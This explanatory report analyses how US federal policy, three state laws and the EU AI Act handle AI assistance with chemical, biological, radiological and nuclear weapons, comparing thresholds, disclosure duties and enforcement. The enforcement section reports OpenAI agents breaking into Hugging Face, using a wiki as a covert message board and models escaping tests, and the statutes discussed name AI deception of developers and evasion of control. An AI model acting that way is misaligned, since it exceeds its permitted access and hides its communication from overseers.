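The biological threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left another gap. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens. Its developer could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without making them a majority of the data. The model might then match a specialised tool while staying below the general threshold and outside the biological one. Galactica, a language model for science, had already been trained on text together with protein and genetic databases, using more than 10^23 operations.

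The lower threshold also referred only to biological sequence data. Tools that design small molecules are the most relevant to chemical weapons and among the most common in Epoch AI's survey, but many learn from chemical databases, so the threshold would not apply to them. Models that predict specific properties of proteins, such as AlphaFold, need about a tenth as much computation as the leading protein language models, Epoch AI found, so they were less likely to reach 10^23 operations.

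In 2024, Epoch AI's figures suggested that many more models would soon cross the 10^23 threshold. Training computation for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year, and more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. But a later count by Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, showed that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly. Epoch AI now thinks that the quality and supply of data limit biology models more than computation does, and that computation may matter even less for misuse.

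### Open tools and proposals to control them

The share of these tools with open weights depends on which ones you count. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the vast majority of the nearly one hundred sequence models it analyzed were free to download. In its 2026 survey, which covers many more kinds of tool, about 23% had open weights. That figure probably understates how accessible the tools are, since 58% came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data. Only 3.8% were available solely through an online interface that the developer controls.

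Epoch AI found safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but in only 1.4% of the other models. Many of the models without safeguards do nothing an attacker would want, so they are not necessarily dangerous. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives a better idea of where the concern lies. In earlier work, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and rated 13 "Red" for high concern and 15 "Amber", which called for individual follow-up. RAND now plans continuous monitoring, since a single assessment soon goes out of date.

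General models may also make the specialised ones easier to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, reports that AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. A novice might therefore gain some abilities that used to require training. A regulator who tests the general model and the biological tool separately could miss what they can do together.

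Because computation identifies these tools poorly, recent proposals focus on data and access:

- *Restricting data.* Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a plan to keep most biological data open but reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists.
- *Restricting access to the tools.* NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework under which developers rate a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate.
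- *Export controls.* The Johns Hopkins center suggested in 2024 that the government consider narrow controls on models with especially worrying biological abilities.

The case for restricting data is strong if data is the main constraint. But the plan can protect only data that is not yet public, and biologists have shared their data freely for decades. Axios notes that tighter access could slow research. The restrictions would mainly affect universities, which produce most of the published tools, since drug companies already keep much of their data to themselves.

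Some developers have left data on dangerous viruses out of training. The Johns Hopkins center warned that this protection may not last once the weights are public, because someone else can train the model further. Managed access avoids that problem only as long as the developer keeps the weights private.

### Is computation a good stand-in for danger?

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, so a government can use that figure to get warning of a dangerous model before the model exists. The figure takes little effort to measure, and officials can check it against chips and electricity bills. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and because few companies can afford them, a high threshold spares small developers.

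*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) disputes the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it, so that limiting access to that power is enough to prevent misuse. Gupta and Reddie argue that a small system with the right data can be dangerous while staying far below a compute threshold, and that a huge model may have no plausible use as a weapon. Better algorithms make it more likely over time that a dangerous system will fall below the threshold. Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export limits.

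They also argue that the US government never defined what it meant by turning AI into a weapon, so officials had no fixed test for changing a threshold. As a result, they say, debate shifted towards trade and industrial advantage, and restrictions came and went without evidence that the danger had changed. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 fits this account well, since the White House revoked it without giving an assessment of weapons risk.

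The argument that small models can be dangerous has weaker support for CBRN weapons. Most of the examples are military, such as the small models that Ukraine's forces run on modest hardware and a dataset for recognising equipment on naval ships. These examples show that a small model can matter in war, but provide little evidence on whether one can help a novice make a pathogen. The most relevant example is earlier research in which scientists used a drug-discovery system to propose thousands of potentially lethal compounds. Together with the evidence on biological design tools, this research is enough to show that a single threshold for all models would miss real risks.

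The order's definition of the frontier included performance at dangerous tasks, so Gupta and Reddie are less fair to its text when they write that it defined the frontier by size and computation instead of by tasks. The computation threshold only determined who had to report, and only until Commerce set better conditions. Commerce never set them, so in practice the threshold mattered more than the definition.

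They propose instead to define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability, and to have a government centre test models continually on dangerous tasks. If the tests showed that someone could achieve a dangerous result on ordinary chips, Commerce would have to revise its thresholds. Their definition is very broad. It covers psychological as well as physical harm and anything that gives an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could include propaganda tools and military logistics software. They accept that developers could tailor models to the tests and that computation has some relevance.

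Compute is a poor proxy for danger, but how much that matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Under the order, the developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to do some paperwork, which is a tolerable burden in return for early warning. If crossing the same threshold meant a ban or a licence requirement, the government would need much better evidence that the model was dangerous. Missing a dangerous small model is harmful in either case, but lowering the general threshold far enough to catch it would also cover many harmless ones.

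A fixed threshold also goes out of date. In September 2024, Commerce said that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI, in a comparison with biology, now puts frontier training runs at about that level. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computation, so a threshold that once covered only the most capable models gradually covers ordinary ones too, and misses smaller models with the same abilities. The order told Commerce to update the conditions regularly, which could have helped, but Commerce did not do so.

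### Open weights and marginal risk

The order also asked Commerce what to do about open-weight models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, took 332 public comments and published NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July. The study asked about marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what already exists. A risk counted as marginal only if it passed three comparisons:

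1. It is greater for the open model than for a similar model whose developer keeps the weights.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
3. It goes beyond the risk from open-weight models that people can already download.

Suppose a new open model can explain a sensitive laboratory method. If a search engine explains the method equally well, the model fails the second comparison, and restricting the model would achieve little. If last year's open models also explain the method, the new model fails the third comparison.

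The third comparison makes sense for a single release, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. It is less reassuring over a series of releases, since each model may add too little to the one before to seem worth restricting, even though the last is far more dangerous than the first. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. The senators' 2024 bill had the opposite problem, because it compared each new frontier model with a world without frontier models.

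NTIA concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with CBRN weapons than they could find on the internet. It added that obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work might be bigger obstacles than getting information, and that future studies should treat each of the four kinds of weapon separately. It also recommended considering sufficiently capable biological design tools of any size, even though the order's definition excluded most of them.

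NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It found that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time but did not rule them out for the future. It recommended that officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. Restrictions would also make it harder for independent researchers to find flaws in models and for businesses to run them without sending private data to anyone else. If other countries kept releasing open-weight models, US limits might achieve little.

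The Johns Hopkins center had urged more preparation. It accepted that small early trials had found no significant uplift, but argued that current models' abilities were a poor guide to what models could do in the next few years. NTIA acknowledged that evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release, when it was too late. It therefore suggested watching the leading closed models, because open ones were likely to match them within months or years.

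That warning sign has since appeared. Several developers of closed models can no longer rule out that their models could provide meaningful help with biological weapons. A developer can put filters around a closed model but cannot enforce them when people run the weights on their own computers. By NTIA's reasoning, the case for restricting some future open-weight models is therefore stronger than it was in July 2024. That case is not conclusive, because the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant gain in novices' success, and a US restriction would not bind the Chinese companies that now release capable open models.

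NTIA's advice also depended on the government being able to notice such changes. NTIA said that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them, and recommended building it. Six months later, the revocation of the executive order ended the mandatory reports that would have supplied some of the evidence.

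## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and all three describe the weapons danger in the same words, as a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The wording comes from a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. Since then, what developers must do about the danger has changed more than the wording.

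### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 and drew heavily on the Biden order. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and versions of those models whose further training cost more than $10 million.

The bill focused on "critical harm", which included the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that caused mass casualties. It set no number for "mass casualties". Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed largely on its own also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other harms of similar gravity were covered too. The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model.

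The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and from 2026 it would have needed an independent audit every year. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill went much further than the EU's AI Act in regulating general-purpose models.

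Supporters of the bill included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both prominent AI researchers, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biosecurity. OpenAI opposed it, as did the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng and several California Democrats in Congress. Much of the dispute concerned the "reasonable care" standard, which critics said would require a developer to be confident that nobody could use its model to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that the standard did not demand certainty and that existing law already held developers to it.

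The shutdown duty worried developers of open-weight models, who cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, and Wiener narrowed it. He also dropped a proposed new regulator and perjury penalties for false statements. The legislature then passed the bill by wide margins.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His point about specialised models applies to biological design tools, but it is a better argument for adding those tools to the bill than for leaving the large models out. The law Newsom signed a year later doesn't cover those tools either.

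### SB 53's weapons clause

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which appeared in June 2025 and stressed transparency. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper published that May by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though potentially catastrophic. When the evidence is this uncertain, a law that makes companies disclose what they know is easier to defend than one that stops releases.

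Wiener's second bill, SB 53, is a disclosure law of this kind. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

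- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet it. Five separate poisonings with 20 victims each would not, even though they would harm more people in total. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100, according to CSIS.

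The law does not define "expert-level assistance". The phrase describes the quality of the help, not the person who receives it, so it can include help for a trained virologist, which the Biden order's weapons example left out. But it might not include the simple instructions that might be enough for a crude chemical attack.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline for measuring uplift therefore includes textbooks, journals and websites, but not other chatbots. If a free open-weight model already gives the same help as a new one, the new model would add no marginal risk by NTIA's test. SB 53's exclusion would not apply, however, because the older model is a foundation model. The developer could still argue that its model would not "materially contribute" to an attack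 that the older one already made possible, but the statute does not settle whether that argument works.

The 2025 laboratory trial used nearly the same baseline. A company that compares its new model only with a competitor's has not tested whether the exclusion applies. The exclusion may also grow over time, because if users post a model's answers on a public website, that website is a source other than a foundation model.

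SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the requirement of $100 million in training costs. The count includes later training as well as the original run. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is a frontier model, because its total is 1.1 × 10^26.

The law has no lower threshold for biology, unlike the Biden order. It also applies only to models with broad training data and general abilities, so it would not cover a DNA model such as Evo 2, whatever its size. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but cannot change them itself.

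### Three answers from a model

Suppose that someone asks a frontier model three questions about a dangerous substance.

The model's reply to the first prompt is a fact found in standard textbooks. The exclusion covers this reply whatever the user's intent, and the help is hardly expert-level.

In the second case, the model collects facts from dozens of public papers into a clear overview that may not exist anywhere else. If a published review article covers the same ground, the exclusion applies. If not, the developer could argue that all the information was already public, and a regulator could reply that an expert's work consists largely of finding the right facts, discarding the wrong ones and putting the rest in order. The four US senators who proposed a federal framework in 2024 were worried about this kind of help. Excluding every compilation would therefore remove much of the reason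 for the law, but counting them all would bring in ordinary literature reviews. The statute relies on the words "substantially similar form" to separate the two and gives no test for applying them.

In the third example, the user describes a procedure that failed, and the model works out what probably went wrong. This is the clearest case of expert-level assistance. A laboratory manual may explain the general principle, but the diagnosis depends on the user's own results, so no public source is likely to contain it. The answer therefore probably falls outside the exclusion. But a vaccine researcher might need the same advice, and it matters under SB 53 only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that such help will contribute to more than 50 casualties.

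SB 53 requires a developer to judge the risk from the whole model across all its users. The law does not require anyone to classify individual answers in this way, but answers like these are evidence for that judgement. The published evidence is mixed, so two careful companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions. Models' scores on virology tests suggest that they can already give expert-level help, but the laboratory trial leaves open whether that help contributes much to a finished weapon.

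### What a developer must do

The uncertainty matters less than it would if SB 53 prohibited models that pose a catastrophic risk. The law mostly requires developers to explain how they deal with the risk and then to do what they said.

Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

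The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it adds when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk with each new model. Every three months, it normally also has to send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

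Each company chooses its own thresholds, so one that set a very lenient threshold for help with biological weapons, disclosed it and kept to it would comply with the law. The legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. For them, the main change is that breaking a published promise can now cost up to $1 million.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. These grounds could easily cover details of tests of whether a model can assist with weapons, so the public may learn least about the risk most often used to justify the law.

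The incident reporting rules have a similar gap. A critical safety incident must involve one of four things: access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 do not appear to fit any of these. A company can keep secret a failed attempt to get weapons help, or a successful one that has not yet hurt anybody.

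Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the law covers. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because companies rarely publish how many operations they used and nobody can estimate this reliably for every model. The law directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

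### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But its definition of harm was narrower, with three conditions that SB 53 lacks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them: the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, those actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it, and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it by other means.

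Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York (2025). Legislators got some of their provisions restored, and Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

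The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same weapons clause, casualty and damage thresholds, and public-availability exclusion as California's law. New York therefore ended up with a broader definition of the danger and weaker consequences for creating it than before the amendment. The two changes fit together because a vaguer test can work for a duty to write about a risk, while a ban on releases needs a precise one to avoid keeping useful products off the market by mistake.

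The New York law is still somewhat stricter than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, whereas in California it need only describe its approach. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for the office's work. The office can pass incident reports to other agencies, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But negotiators removed the original bill's protections for whistleblowers and its requirement for outside audits.

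### Illinois, audits and liability

Illinois enacted the third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It has the same weapons clause and exclusion as the California and New York laws. The table draws on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

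| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

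Illinois is the first state to require audits. Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor, who may not have a financial interest in the company and whose fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and examines its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

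An auditor does not have to decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The audit is still useful because the auditor may see the unredacted documents. If a company has withheld its weapons tests from the public on security grounds, someone outside the company can still check that it ran the tests it promised. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

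Illinois legislators also considered using a weapons clause to protect developers from lawsuits. Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not have been liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol. A developer could also have qualified for this protection by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a CBRN weapon or from a crime that a model committed without meaningful human involvement.

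SB 3444 took its vocabulary from SB 1047, but a broader definition of critical harm would have given developers more immunity, whereas in SB 1047 it would have given them more to prevent. To recover damages from a qualifying developer, victims of a chemical attack would have had to prove recklessness or intent, not just carelessness. The protection would have applied only to attacks with at least 100 casualties, so a careless developer could have been liable for a small attack but immune for a large one.

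Latham & Watkins's July 2026 comparison of enacted laws does not include SB 3444. Unlike SB 3444, SB 315 preserves whatever rights and remedies victims have under existing law, though it gives them no new right to sue.

Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, used SB 53's definition and would have banned large developers from using or releasing a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". A company's right to sell its product could have depended on the difficult question of how to classify a compilation of public facts.

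### The burden on developers

Opponents of these laws often argue that the state should punish people who misuse a model rather than regulate the model itself. During the dispute over SB 1047, Ng wanted lawmakers to focus on specific harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* calls the mandates for frontier models misguided and criticizes their spread from state to state, sometimes attached to child safety measures.

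Supporters reply that punishment comes too late. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois Senate, said the aim was to have safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Governor Pritzker argued that without such rules a few companies could "evade accountability" and leave ordinary people to bear the consequences (Daily Herald).

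Pritzker's argument is hard to reconcile with the law he signed, which lets each company set its own thresholds and gives victims no new way to recover their losses. Edly-Allen's argument is stronger. Making a chemical or biological weapon is already a serious crime, but the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or escape detection. The developer is also the only party that can test a model and change it before anyone else has access.

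The laws do not excuse the attacker, and New York's expressly allows a developer to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. The cost to developers is modest, since the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. This weakens the complaint that the laws burden developers, but it also means that the fine alone will not deter a rich company from breaking its promises.

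### The first year

Only California's law has been in force during 2026, and outsiders have little evidence of how well it works. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries annually from January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, concluded in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) that mandatory transparency was the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This conclusion concerns the laws' design and does not show that they have made a weapons attack less likely.

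Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a company can hardly avoid all three. Federal bills have borrowed from the state texts, even though President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those closest to existing industry practice had become law.

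## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers of advanced AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice lists CBRN attacks and accidents as one of several such risks, but the Act itself has no separate rule on weapons.

### Which models count

The Act's rules on models apply to general-purpose AI models. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112*. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models need technical documentation and a copyright policy. CSIS puts the threshold for these duties at 10^23 operations.

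Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* summarises the Act's definition of this as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

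A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's text of *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took more than three times that many, though it fell short of the US threshold.

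A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold. That power partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that small models can also be dangerous. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it probably could not designate a DNA model such as Evo 2.

### Where the weapons appear

The Act names the weapons in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles. Recitals guide how courts read the law but do not create duties. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, notes that "international approaches" have identified CBRN risks, including the ways AI could lower "barriers to entry" for developing, acquiring or using weapons. The Biden order used almost the same phrase, and CSIS found that the EU's negotiators used the order's compute threshold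 as a benchmark.

The binding duties are in Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Because these duties are broad, the Commission appointed independent experts to write a more detailed code, which it published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

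*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every developer following its safety and security chapter to examine four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes.

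The CBRN entry covers a model that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. Increasing the harm can include helping trained scientists. The entry also covers accidents, and it does not exclude information that is already public. To estimate the risk, developers must research what people can already find on the web and what competing models can do.

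### One model, from testing to release

The EU presumes that a chatbot trained with 3 × 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, although California would not treat it as a frontier model. Its developer must notify the Commission and adopt a safety framework at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

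The company first writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one, a person with some university biology uses the chatbot to plan an attack and to work out why laboratory steps have failed. The company then models the risk by tracing the path from the chatbot's answers to an attack and assessing at which stages the chatbot's help would matter. This should keep the company from treating a good score on a biology quiz as proof of danger, since the attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

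The chapter suggests testing models with question sets, attempts to provoke dangerous answers and trials with human participants. It also mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which may help with nuclear weapons, where the real answers are secret. Testers must have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and work at least as hard to draw out its abilities as a plausible attacker would. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices took twice as long, so few companies are likely to run one like it before each release.

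Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searches early and finds nobody suitable or the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. If the earlier model was on the market before the code was published, it need not have gone through the whole process, provided the company knows it well enough and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose it requires extra safeguards for a chatbot that doubles a novice's chance of success. Its trial finds that the chatbot multiplies that chance by 1.5, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 2.5. The central estimate is below the threshold of 2, but the top of the range is above it.

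The chapter requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. A company whose margin covers the whole range would act as if the model had reached the limit. The margin only has to be "appropriate", however, so a bolder company could choose a narrower one and release the model as it is. As in California, the developer sets its own limit, but in the EU it must justify that limit to a regulator and may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable.

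Our company adds a filter for dangerous biology and restricts some functions to vetted users. It tests whether people can get around these measures, then assesses the risk again. If the filter withstands these tests, the company can release the model. Publishing the weights would be much harder to justify, because the safeguards would have to withstand attempts to remove them by further training.

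The company must also protect the model's weights from theft. At a minimum, it has to plan for insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. It has to plan for state-backed thieves only if it expects them. A model weaker than one whose weights are already public is exempt from the security measures, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

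Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable, what would make that judgement wrong and how the model did in every relevant test. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each test, which makes it harder for the company to show only the reassuring ones. The public may see no more than a summary.

If someone later uses the chatbot in a poisoning that kills one person, the company must report the death within ten days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is 15 days for a serious injury, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and two for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attempt that the filter stops counts only as a "near miss", which may oblige the company to review its framework, but the chapter sets no deadline for reporting it. The AI Office could therefore remain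 unaware of cases like the five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

### Who signed

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

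A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Meta's complaint has some basis. CSIS notes that the Act makes outside evaluation optional, whereas the code requires it with exceptions, and that the industry objected to the difference. Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047 before helping to lead work on the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". His argument applies particularly well to weapons tests, because a company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a product.

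### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out its powers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. The Commission can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

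The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 developers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. Developers with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

The most serious cases so far have concerned AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI later filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report, which matters because reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident.

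On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. By late November it was still asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. In the same month, several civil society groups wrote to the European Council, urging EU leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced and to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their test results and computation.

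These cases also raised doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, although the code calls for signatories to manage risks during development too. Whether the Act covers unreleased models also matters for weapons, because a developer's staff, or a thief, could use one that has no safeguards.

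None of these incidents involved CBRN weapons, so nobody knows how strictly the Commission would judge a company's weapons assessment. It may also lack the staff to judge one. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The experts who led work on the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit.

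### Wider than the American laws

In 2026, CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider range of harms than those of the US states.

| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation |
| Known models above it, May 2026 | 3 | About 18 |
| Main risks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by a model, loss of control | CBRN attacks and accidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and other harms to society |
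| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No fixed number; one death can be a reportable incident |

The contrast in the last row is smaller than it looks. The American figures define which risks a developer must plan for, while the EU's figure of one death applies to incidents it must report afterwards. To count as systemic in the EU, a risk must still have a significant effect on the market and be able to spread at scale, so a model that might contribute to one poisoning would not qualify on that ground alone. California also requires reports of some incidents in which only one person is hurt.

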